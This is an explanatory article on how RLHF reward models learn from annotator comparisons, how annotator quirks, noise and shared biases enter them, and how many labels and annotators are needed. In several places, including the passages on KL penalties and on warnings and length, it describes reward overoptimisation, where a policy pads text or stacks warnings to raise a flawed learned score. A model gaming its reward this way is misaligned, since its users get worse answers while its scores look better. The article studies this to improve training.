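# How reward models overfit to annotators' quirks, and how much preference data they need

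## How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then use its scores to train or steer the original language model, which RLHF papers call the policy. This lets developers score millions of answers without having annotators read them.

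The preference datasets used to train reward models are small compared with the range of things people ask a language model, and the labels often come from a few dozen paid contractors. A reward model may learn what makes an answer good, or it may learn an annotator quirk, which is a stable habit of one annotator that the system's users do not share. The two questions are therefore what a reward model learns when it has few labels, or labels from few people, and how many labels are enough.

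### From one comparison to a score

In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes it to "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up one preference comparison. The reward model receives only this comparison, without the annotator's reason and usually without the strength of the preference. Some interfaces ask for strength on five- or eight-point scales, but Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers mostly reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected before training.

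The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. They removed the layer that predicts the next piece of text and trained the rest to output a single number. The model scores each answer separately, given the prompt, and the two scores are compared only in the training formula.

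That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that item A beats item B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network more naturally outputs numbers of either sign, so one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, and the formula becomes

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r_A - r_B))
```

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores to make the human-written summaries in its dataset average zero.

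Training lowers a loss, which for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Strength of the push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
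| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The push in the last column is one minus the predicted probability, so it is largest when the model has a comparison backwards and close to zero when the model already predicts the label with confidence. It never reaches zero, so the best fit to a single label for A over B, taken alone, is an infinite gap. If a hundred people judged the pair and 73 chose A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. With only one label for the pair, the model can learn a probability like 73% only from other, similar pairs. Repeated passes over the same data can widen the gaps on the training pairs without teaching the model anything more about people. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives a single pass as the most common practice for this reason.

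A reward model can overfit within a single pass over its training data. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer appeared in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted. Putting all of a prompt's comparisons into one update prevented this and gave much better accuracy on validation data. So a thousand comparisons from thirty prompts hold far less information than a thousand from a thousand prompts.

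Bradley-Terry is also an odd choice for scoring language-model answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces it to the matching of players in games, and notes that language-model answers are compared with one another only sparsely. A chess player's rating summarises a record against many opponents, but a typical answer in a preference dataset is compared with only one other answer, or a handful, and never appears again. The reward model therefore has to score it by features of its text that it shares with other answers, such as accuracy, tone or length, and the difficulty lies in which of these features the reward model learns to use.

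Score gaps vary widely in practice. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same public Anthropic dialogue data, shuffled differently each time, and averaged the ten gaps for each pair. When a prompt asked for a singer's home address, the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that supplied it, and the average gap was 9.16, a predicted preference above 99.9%. For a request to plan a running routine, the two answers were nearly identical follow-up questions, and the gap was 0.0027, a predicted preference of about 50%. For a question on how to study for a test, the gap was −5.86, which means the models gave the annotator's choice about a 0.3% chance even though they had been trained on that label. Roughly a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap. Wang and colleagues took these for likely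 labelling errors, and many probably are, but an annotator with unusual but consistent taste would also produce negative gaps.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which does not change the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert's lecture, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system returns the first.

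Selection does change which answers come out, though, and the usual measure of that change is KL divergence. Take an answer from the new system and ask how many times more likely the new system was to produce it than the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the new system's answers. It is zero when the two behave identically. For best-of-N it has an exact value. An answer that outscores a fraction F of the starting policy's answers becomes N × F^(N−1) times as likely to come out, and averaging the logarithm gives

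```
KL = log N - (N - 1)/N
```

This is 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Increasing N 64-fold, from 8 to 512, moves the system only four units further from where it started.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in the early OpenAI work, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the raw score. They maximised

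```
R = r(prompt, answer) - β × log( probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy )
```

The second term is a KL penalty, and β sets its strength. With β at 0.05, an answer that the new policy has made a hundred times more likely loses 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23 points of reward. With β at 0.35 it loses 1.6, which only a large gain in score would offset. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained. Small changes in β can greatly change how far the policy drifts. In three runs by Stiennon and colleagues against the same reward model, the KL divergence reached 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05. A divergence of 19.0 is far beyond what best-of-512 reaches, and drift on that scale risks overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while people's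 opinion of the answers falls.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective above gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant for the prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is β times the logarithm of how much more likely it makes an answer than the starting policy does, again up to a constant. The constant cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so this implicit reward can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one to rise by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), so spread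 over a hundred tokens this is only about 10% a token. DPO uses the same labels and the same formula as a reward model, so its results also depend on whose judgment the labels reflect.

### Accuracy, agreement and the ceiling

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, meaning the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5, but a policy trained on those scores responds to the size. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The way the data is split also matters. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. An ordinary random split of the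 comparisons leaves the same annotators in both sets, and a model can then score well by predicting their habits.

We have to compare a reward model's accuracy with the agreement between annotators, which is how often two people who judge the same pair choose the same answer. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement among their annotators, and Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6%. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models with student annotators, reports 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, used graduates who had passed a qualification test, and their agreement still averaged 67%, ranging from about 60% to 74% across kinds of task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports much lower figures, 38% and 46%, but its annotators picked the best of four answers, so chance agreement was 25%.

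Disagreement among annotators limits a reward model's measured accuracy, because the test labels come from the same pool of annotators. If 83% of the pool would choose response A over response B, two annotators drawn at random agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%. A perfect reward model always scores A higher, so it matches a random annotator 83% of the time. It can't do better because the text doesn't reveal which annotator will label the pair. If every pair has this split, 72% agreement between annotators corresponds to a maximum accuracy of 83%.

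The same 72% agreement rate can also arise if everyone agrees on 44% of the pairs and the pool splits evenly on the rest. The best possible accuracy is then 44% plus half of 56%, which is 72%. For every other mixture with that agreement rate, the best possible accuracy falls between these two cases, so the agreement rate is the lowest value it can take.

Stiennon and colleagues' results hint at where in the range real data lie. When they took the majority vote of three annotators on pairs with several labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A majority vote would have gained nothing if the data had been a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin tosses, and would have raised agreement to about 78% if every pair had been equally contested. The observed figure is close to the second case, though the subset was small and the researchers were not drawn from the annotator pool.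 Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% on the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, which is about as well as another person would predict those choices but doesn't show that the models had nothing left to learn.

Agreement also varies with the pairs, the annotators and the instructions. In the summarisation work it ranged from about 65%, for the hardest pairs and least proficient annotators, to about 85% for the easiest pairs and most proficient annotators. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other reached about 95%. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on images and text, revised its instructions over several pilot rounds and raised the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons from 63% to 75%. Some tests also keep only the pairs that annotators agree on. One of *RMB*'s checks uses only pairs on which three annotators all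 agreed, which raises the accuracy a reward model can reach. An accuracy of 80% on one test set may therefore be a worse result than 72% on another.

### Who judges, and how often

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and chose them with a screening test. They kept the team small to make close communication with full-time annotators easier. Stiennon and colleagues hired in a similar way. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce the data for the most popular models, and a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. Companies also collect choices from users of their products, and many teams replace some or all of the human labels with judgments from another language model. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference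 data and an account of how its developers collected it.

Benchmarks commonly collect three or four judgments per pair, while training sets mostly have one. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason. Stiennon and colleagues wanted as many labelled pairs as possible, and 60,000 labels can cover 60,000 pairs judged once or 20,000 judged three times. Their experience favoured quantity, since dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the others did not help. They did draw 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. Outside such a pool, only one person judges each pair, and nobody can tell from the label alone whether a surprising choice was a slip of attention or a real difference in taste.

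## How a quirk differs from noise, disagreement and shared bias

The same choice in a preference comparison can have different causes. Suppose a user asks what to do about a headache that has lasted three days. Answer A suggests rest, water and a painkiller. Answer B suggests the same and adds that the user should see a doctor if the pain gets worse. An annotator picks B.

An annotator might choose answer B over answer A for several reasons. If nearly everyone would pick B after reading both answers carefully, the label reflects common judgment, which is what developers hope the reward model will learn. If she puts more weight on safety and less on convenience than many other sensible users do, the label reflects a legitimate difference of values. If she likes any answer that mentions a doctor, whatever the question, and few users share that preference, the label reflects a quirk. If the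 whole annotator pool prefers longer answers because they look more thorough, even when the extra text adds nothing, the label reflects a shared bias. If she hesitated before clicking B and would have clicked A an hour later, the label is noise.

### Tests that separate the five

One can ask the same annotator again, ask more people from the same pool, ask a different pool, or have experts review the pair. The five causes respond differently:

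| Cause of the label | Same annotator again | More annotators, same pool | A different pool | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common judgment | Same choice | Most agree | Most agree | Experts endorse it |
| Difference of values | Same choice | The pool splits | The split may change size | Experts find good reasons on both sides |
| Quirk | Same choice | Others outvote it | It rarely recurs | Experts find no reason that users would accept |
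| Shared bias | Same choice | Most agree | Agreement weakens if the new pool lacks the bias | Experts reject it |
| Noise | The choice varies | It averages out | It averages out | The annotator often corrects it |

Asking an annotator the same question again is the easiest check, and it isolates noise. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same polite answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it looked balanced one time and evasive the other. Ghafouri and colleagues class 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes,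 a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding an opinion. They picked only cases with large gaps, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common such noise is.

A repeated comparison should also swap the positions of the two answers, because an annotator who always clicks the left-hand one would otherwise look perfectly reliable. Repeats can't reveal when an annotator consistently interprets the instructions in their own way. In an example from the same paper, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each is consistent, but they keep disagreeing. Their values may be identical, so the remedy is clearer instructions.

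Averaging ratings over many people can separate noise from effects common to a pool of annotators. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of these prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. For two questions about how a security researcher takes an app apart, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual differences cancelled out. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. A 15-point gap between averages over 91 people is unlikely to be noise. Either the pool reacts to certain words or the annotators saw a real difference in danger between the two requests. Ratings from more annotators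 in the same pool could not settle which, but ratings from reactor engineers might.

### Hard cases

A nurse might always prefer the more cautious medical answer. She chooses the same way on repeats, so her choices aren't noise, and most of the pool disagrees with her, so it doesn't share her tendency. Her labels alone can't show whether she has knowledge the pool lacks, different values or a quirk. If other clinicians agree with her about chest pain and can explain why, she has knowledge the pool lacks. Careful users would come to agree with her, so her choice is the common judgment and the majority has the shared bias. If clinicians disagree among themselves about whether to wait a week before taking antibiotics, and patients do too, her preference reflects a difference in values. If she also prefers the answer that sends someone with a paper cut to a doctor, and her colleagues find that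 silly, she has a quirk.

The same habit in one person can therefore fall into three categories, depending on the prompt. A developer who discards all of the nurse's labels loses what she knows about chest pain, but trusting all of them produces a model that overreacts to paper cuts. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), only some disagreement arises because the dissenters are better informed or belong to the group most affected. Dissent alone is therefore weak evidence that a label is right or wrong.

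The categories also depend on whom the system serves. For a tool on a hospital ward, the nurse's caution may be what nearly every user wants. If users don't like bullet points, a preference for them is a quirk when one annotator in forty has it and a shared bias when thirty-five do. If users and most annotators both like bullet points, the preference is common judgment about format.

Group patterns help a little in telling values from quirks, because a quirk should not recur among people with similar histories. Li and colleagues found that people who had met more toxicity online rated prompts as more harmful, while annotators who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings. But such traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variance in ratings. Much of the remaining variance comes from differences in how harmful the prompts are. Still, a demographic questionnaire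 is not enough to sort an annotator's disagreements into values and quirks.

### What more labels remove

A simple model shows how fast each error shrinks. In this model, the intended users put an average weight w, in units of the Bradley-Terry score, on one feature of an answer, such as advice to see a doctor. Annotator a puts weight w + d_a on it, where the deviations d_a are independent across annotators, with mean zero and variance s². With s = 0.5 and w = 0, an annotator one standard deviation above the average picks the answer with the advice over an otherwise equal answer 62% of the time, compared with 38% for an annotator one standard deviation below.

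Each label gives a rough reading of that annotator's own weight, with error variance v. If A annotators share N labels equally, each gives N/A of them. One annotator's average reading then has variance s² from the deviation and v/(N/A), or vA/N, from noise. Averaging over all A annotators divides both parts by A:

```
error variance = s²/A + v/N
```

The noise term falls with every new label, whoever gives it. The quirk term falls only when new people join the pool.

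A realistic value for v is 4. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label on two evenly matched answers, only one of which has the feature, carries p(1 − p) = 1/4 of a unit of information about the weight, and the error variance is the inverse of the information. With s = 0.5 and v = 4, the standard error (the square root of the error variance) comes out as follows:

| Annotators | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
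|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With five annotators, increasing the number of labels from 10,000 to 100,000 leaves the error unchanged to two decimal places. Dividing the original 10,000 labels among 50 people instead cuts the error by two thirds, though recruiting and training the extra people costs money. Under these assumptions, the 40 or so contractors that OpenAI hired for InstructGPT could not bring the error below 0.08, however many labels they produced.

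The two terms are equal when each annotator has given v/s² = 16 labels, counting only pairs that differ in the feature. If one pair in a hundred differs in medical caution, each annotator needs 1,600 labels to reach the same point. For rare features in a small dataset, noise can therefore still be the larger problem, and more labels from the same annotators help.

Quirks average out best when all annotators give equal shares of the labels. If one of five annotators gives 60% of the labels and the other four give 10% each, the quirk term behaves as if there were only 2.5 annotators (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), and the floor rises from 0.22 to 0.32. A pool can therefore average out its quirks less well than its number of annotators suggests.

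A shared bias does not appear in the formula, because the deviations average zero by assumption. If the pool as a whole puts b too much weight on the feature, the mean squared error is b² + s²/A + v/N. With b = 0.3, even unlimited labels from unlimited annotators from that pool would leave an error of 0.3.

Differences in values cause another problem, which adding annotators doesn't solve. If half the users put a weight of +1 on blunt answers and the other half put −1, the average is zero. A reward model trained on data from enough annotators will estimate that average precisely and so give bluntness no weight, although every user cares about it.

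### Does more data cure overfitting?

A large enough dataset cures overfitting if three assumptions hold. The first is that errors in the labels are independent, so they cancel out as labels accumulate. The second is that the annotators represent the people the system will serve, so what remains after the errors cancel is those people's judgment. The third is that the answers the reward model will later score resemble the ones it trained on, so a model that is right about the training answers will also be right about the later ones.

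Noise is independent from one label to the next, but a quirk recurs across an annotator's labels, so collecting more labels from the same person doesn't average it out. If five people provide 100,000 labels, the small number of people limits accuracy. Randomly splitting the comparisons into training and test sets hides the problem because the same annotators' labels end up in both. Only a test on annotators kept out of training can reveal it.

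Annotators' deviations may also be correlated, for instance because one trainer taught them all the task. The correlated part is in effect a shared bias. If the correlation between any two annotators' deviations is 0.2 and s is 0.5, the variance can't fall below 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, however many annotators are added. That is a standard error of 0.22, the same as for five independent annotators.

Annotators don't represent the users if they share a bias or if their mix of values differs from the users'. The mix can differ even when every annotator is careful and free of quirks. If 40% of users want blunt criticism of their writing but only 10% of annotators do, collecting more labels from the same pool makes the estimate of that 10% more precise but doesn't move it toward 40%.

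When a policy trains against the reward model, it searches for answers that score well, so its answers can stop resembling the training answers. Suppose the reward model's weight on warnings is too high by 0.22, and the training answers contained at most one warning. On those answers, the error turns an even choice into a 55% preference for the answer with the warning, which hardly anyone would notice. If the policy learns to write ten warnings and each adds the same amount to the score, the error is 2.2 and the predicted preference is 90%. Any error left in a weight grows this way, but errors from quirks and shared biases remain even in large datasets. A quirk or shared bias can also lead the reward model to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicted the training labels without being the reason for the preference. For example, longer answers might be more complete in the training data,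 but not once a policy pads its text.

### Measuring inconsistency

Training sets rarely contain repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised a measure that works without them. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only theme labels on which three language models agreed. For every annotator who had rated at least five prompts in a theme, they divided the variance of those ratings by the average variance of random sets of the same size drawn from all of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Most annotators scored below 1 on average.

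Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient, and that weighting all annotators equally will make the pooled ratings too permissive. Their abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. But if the two groups are the same size, removing one shifts the overall mean by half the gap, about 6.6 points.

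A bigger problem is that the ratio measures more than inconsistency. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms from families of prompts that run in steps from harmless to clearly dangerous, and average human ratings rose with the intended level (a rank correlation of 0.59). One annotator might rate five prompts on the same theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 (a variance of 800), while another rates them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 (a variance of 50). If random sets of each person's ratings vary about equally, the second annotator looks far more consistent, but the first may just have noticed that the prompts differ. Rating a whole theme as harmful lowers the ratio and raises the mean rating, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts.

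The other headline figure is that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The headline figure appears to be the sum of the two, 18.7%, but filtering out the inconsistent half flips only 11.3%. The prompts also oversample borderline cases, with 64% aimed at the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in the average changes the label. Dropping half the annotators at random would flip some labels too, and the analysis doesn't include that comparison.

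The ratio varies more with the theme than with the annotator. In a statistical model of the PluriHarms ratios, differences between themes account for about half of the variation, and stable differences between annotators account for about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait and that demographic or psychological variables barely predict it. Removing annotators because their average ratio is high therefore also removes many consistent judgments.

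### What filtering throws away

The standard objection to filtering is that it discards real viewpoints along with careless work. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets whose creators had kept the responses of known spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 people, including 40 spammers, answered a survey about crowd work. Common filters that rank annotators by their labelling behaviour often removed people who disagreed instead of the spammers. On the survey data, no filter classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine annotators.

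Most spammers gave answers whose distribution looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out gave unusually uniform answers, such as "No" to every question. A filter for erratic annotators misses these uniform spammers, and they would score perfectly on a repeat test.

Many minority labels are also reasonable. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) manually checked 100 disagreements from a dataset of posts labelled for sexism and classed 76% as valid, meaning that the minority's label could be explained and justified. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, adds that agreement scores give data managers a reason to remove annotators who give minority labels, since the scores rise when those annotators leave. The OpenAI summarisation team gained nothing by leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the others.

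The objection is weaker against filtering on true repeats, because a dissenter with settled views gives the same answer twice and passes the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job. They ask for 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to rank the rest. An annotator whose true self-agreement rate is 80% could easily score from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats. They say it is still an open question whether filtering or down-weighting by such scores produces better reward models.

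### Training with estimated disagreement

Another approach keeps every annotator and tells the reward model which pairs are contested. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, did this without hiring anyone. For each training pair they sampled ten judgments from Llama-3 70B, an open language model, and turned the split into a margin m between 0 and 1. A 10–0 split gives m = 1, 9–1 gives 0.8 and 5–5 gives 0. They then subtracted the margin inside the usual loss:

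```
loss = -log( 1 / (1 + e^-(r_chosen - r_rejected - m)) )
```

At a score gap of 1, the push to widen the gap is 0.27 for a contested pair and 0.50 for a unanimous one. Training therefore separates the answers further when all ten judgments agree. Contested pairs keep the ordinary loss, so training does not pull them back towards 50%.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the result on 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators estimated how ten people would divide on each pair, and the researchers compared their average estimate with the reward model's predicted probability. On the two datasets that the model had not trained on, the correlation rose from 0.377 to 0.488. On the four training datasets it rose only from 0.734 to 0.749, and it fell slightly on two of them. The gains came mostly from questions with several acceptable answers, such as which season is best. With 25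 pairs, a correlation near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so the results for single datasets are weak evidence. Another weakness is that the synthetic judgments are ten samples from one model, which show how unsure that model is but all share its biases. Padmakumar and colleagues caution that the evidence is mixed on whether language models can stand in for varied human opinion.

Real labels from several people avoid that weakness. If six of ten annotators prefer an answer, training can use 60% as the target. Training on all ten labels as separate examples is equivalent in theory, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models trained this way still scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs with high agreement. A likely reason is that a score gap learned on clear cases carries over to disputed ones with similar features.

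Some newer reward models have a separate output for disagreement. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), models train on the share of annotators who chose each answer, and some predict both a mean and a standard deviation. A mean and standard deviation suit opinions that scatter around one centre. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), human ratings often form clusters or opposite camps instead. The paper's model predicts a whole distribution, which more often has several peaks where people disagree more. A second peak may come from a large group of users or from one annotator who labelled many similar answers, and the two look the same unless the dataset records who gave each label.

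## Why few comparisons leave a reward model free to learn quirks

Suppose one annotator labels 50 comparisons of medical answers, and in nearly all of them the answer she picks is more accurate, longer and more likely to mention a doctor than the one she rejects. A reward model can fit her labels equally well by rewarding accuracy, length, mentions of a doctor or any mixture of them, so it's impossible to tell from the labels which rule she used. That would take pairs in which the features favor different answers, such as a short accurate answer against a long wrong one, and small datasets have few of these.

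### How many rules fit the same labels

A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers called its hidden state. The last layer of a reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the score. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the list has 2,048 entries. With 50 comparisons and 2,048 weights, some setting of the weights will almost always rank all 50 pairs correctly, just as 50 equations in 2,048 unknowns almost always have a solution. This holds even if the annotator tossed a coin for every label. Developers usually train the layers below as well, which adds millions more weights. So a perfect fit to a small training set is not evidence that the model has learned the reason for the annotator's choices.

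Coincidences become rarer very quickly as comparisons accumulate. Imagine 10,000 yes/no features that have nothing to do with quality, such as whether the second sentence contains a comma. Suppose that in every pair exactly one of the two answers has each feature, and that the features are independent. Each one then matches the annotator's choice about half the time, as a coin would, but some do better by luck:

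| Comparisons | Matches needed to reach 66% | Irrelevant features expected to reach it | Best match among the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | about 160 | about 76% |
| 100 | 66 | about 9 | about 69% |
| 200 | 132 | 0.04 | about 63% |
| 1,000 | 660 | effectively none | about 56% |

With 50 comparisons, about another 160 features match at most 34% of the labels, and a reward model can use those equally well by giving them negative weights. If the answers also differ in one feature that annotators do care about and follow 66% of the time, about 330 irrelevant features will look at least as predictive. With 1,000 comparisons, the relevant feature will probably match between 630 and 690 labels, while the best-matching irrelevant feature will match only about 560. These numbers are illustrative, because real features overlap and a reward model combines many of them.

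A quirk doesn't disappear in this way. If one annotator gives all 1,000 labels and 66% of the time picks the response that mentions a doctor, that feature will match about 660 of the labels too.

### Why training favours easy features

Training favors some of the rules that fit the comparisons over others. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that each pair changes the last layer by the difference between the two responses' hidden states, multiplied by a factor from the Bradley-Terry loss. Features that differ strongly between the hidden states therefore gain weight fastest.

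Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 units higher than the rejected one on the base model's length feature and 0.3 units higher on its accuracy feature. All weights start at zero, so the push is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the weight on length to 0.15 and the weight on accuracy to 0.015. The score gap is now 0.15 × 3 + 0.015 × 0.3 = 0.4545, and length supplies 99% of it. The difference in length was only ten times the difference in accuracy, but it contributes a hundred times as much to the score gap. As the gap widens, the push shrinks, so further training on these pairs raises the weight on accuracy more and more slowly. A large dataset will usually contain pairs that correct this reliance on length, but a small one may not.

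Because the push never quite reaches zero, reward gaps keep widening even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Hong and colleagues found that the overall size of the last layer's weights stayed close to its starting value in their reward models, so the widening had to come from the hidden states. In two models with 3 billion parameters, the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers moved further apart throughout training, and some pairs ended up much further apart than the rest.

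Hong and colleagues argue that this spread in the hidden states is the main cause of overfitting, which they define as accuracy that keeps rising on familiar prompts and answer-writing models but stalls or falls on new ones. The spread could also be a symptom of overfitting. The stronger evidence for their view is that reward models did better when training limited the spread.

### Why repeated passes make it worse

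Wide gaps between learned scores do the most damage where comparisons are rare. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with a toy problem in which three options, A, B and C, have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should beat either of the others 73% of the time. A thousand comparisons are enough to estimate the gap between A and B well. But the single comparison of A with C favours C 27% of the time, and then the loss keeps falling as C's learned score rises further above A's, without limit. A policy that maximises the learned scores will choose C, even though its true score is 0.

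Stopping early prevents this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one training step on the whole dataset changes each score in proportion to that option's wins minus its losses. Say A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with C. Then A has 461 more wins than losses, C has one more and B has 462 fewer, so A ranks first even though it lost to C. With further steps, the gap between A and B settles at about 1, but C's score keeps rising relative to A's and eventually overtakes it. A single pass over a real dataset takes many small steps, so this proof helps explain the common practice of training for one pass but doesn't fully justify it.

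More comparisons solve the problem only if the rare ones also appear more often. Zhu and colleagues note that for a fixed set of options and fixed rates of comparison, the fitted scores approach the true ones as data accumulate. But they also show that for any dataset size above 500, there is a three-option problem in which the error is arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 9%. In that problem, the rare comparison occurs once on average. The chance that it occurs exactly once is about 37%, and the worse option then wins 27% of the time, so the chance of both is about 10%.

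In a real dataset, a rare feature plays the role of option C. If only one pair contains an answer in verse, one annotator's choice determines what the model learns about verse, and every extra training pass strengthens that preference. Large datasets also have rare features, so quirks can go unchecked there too.

Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels as training proceeds. After each pass, their method mixes every label with the model's own prediction:

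```
new label = (1 - β) × old label + β × predicted probability
```

The paper's language-model experiments used β = 0.7. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 60%, the label of 1 becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. On the next pass, the loss for that pair is lowest at a score gap of 0.94 instead of infinity. In the toy problem, the scores for frequent comparisons reach the right gap before the labels have changed much. For a rare comparison, the label moves towards 50% before the scores have changed much. This timing matters because the paper's equations settle only when every label is 50% and every gap is zero. In the language-model experiments, the researchers ended each pass by restoring the version of the model that had performed best on validation data so far.

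The experiments tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. All the labels came from a gold reward model, a fixed and usually larger reward model that stands in for people. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, but with smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. Policies trained against the smoothed reward models kept improving by the gold model's scores, while ordinary reward models led to overoptimisation within a few thousand steps.

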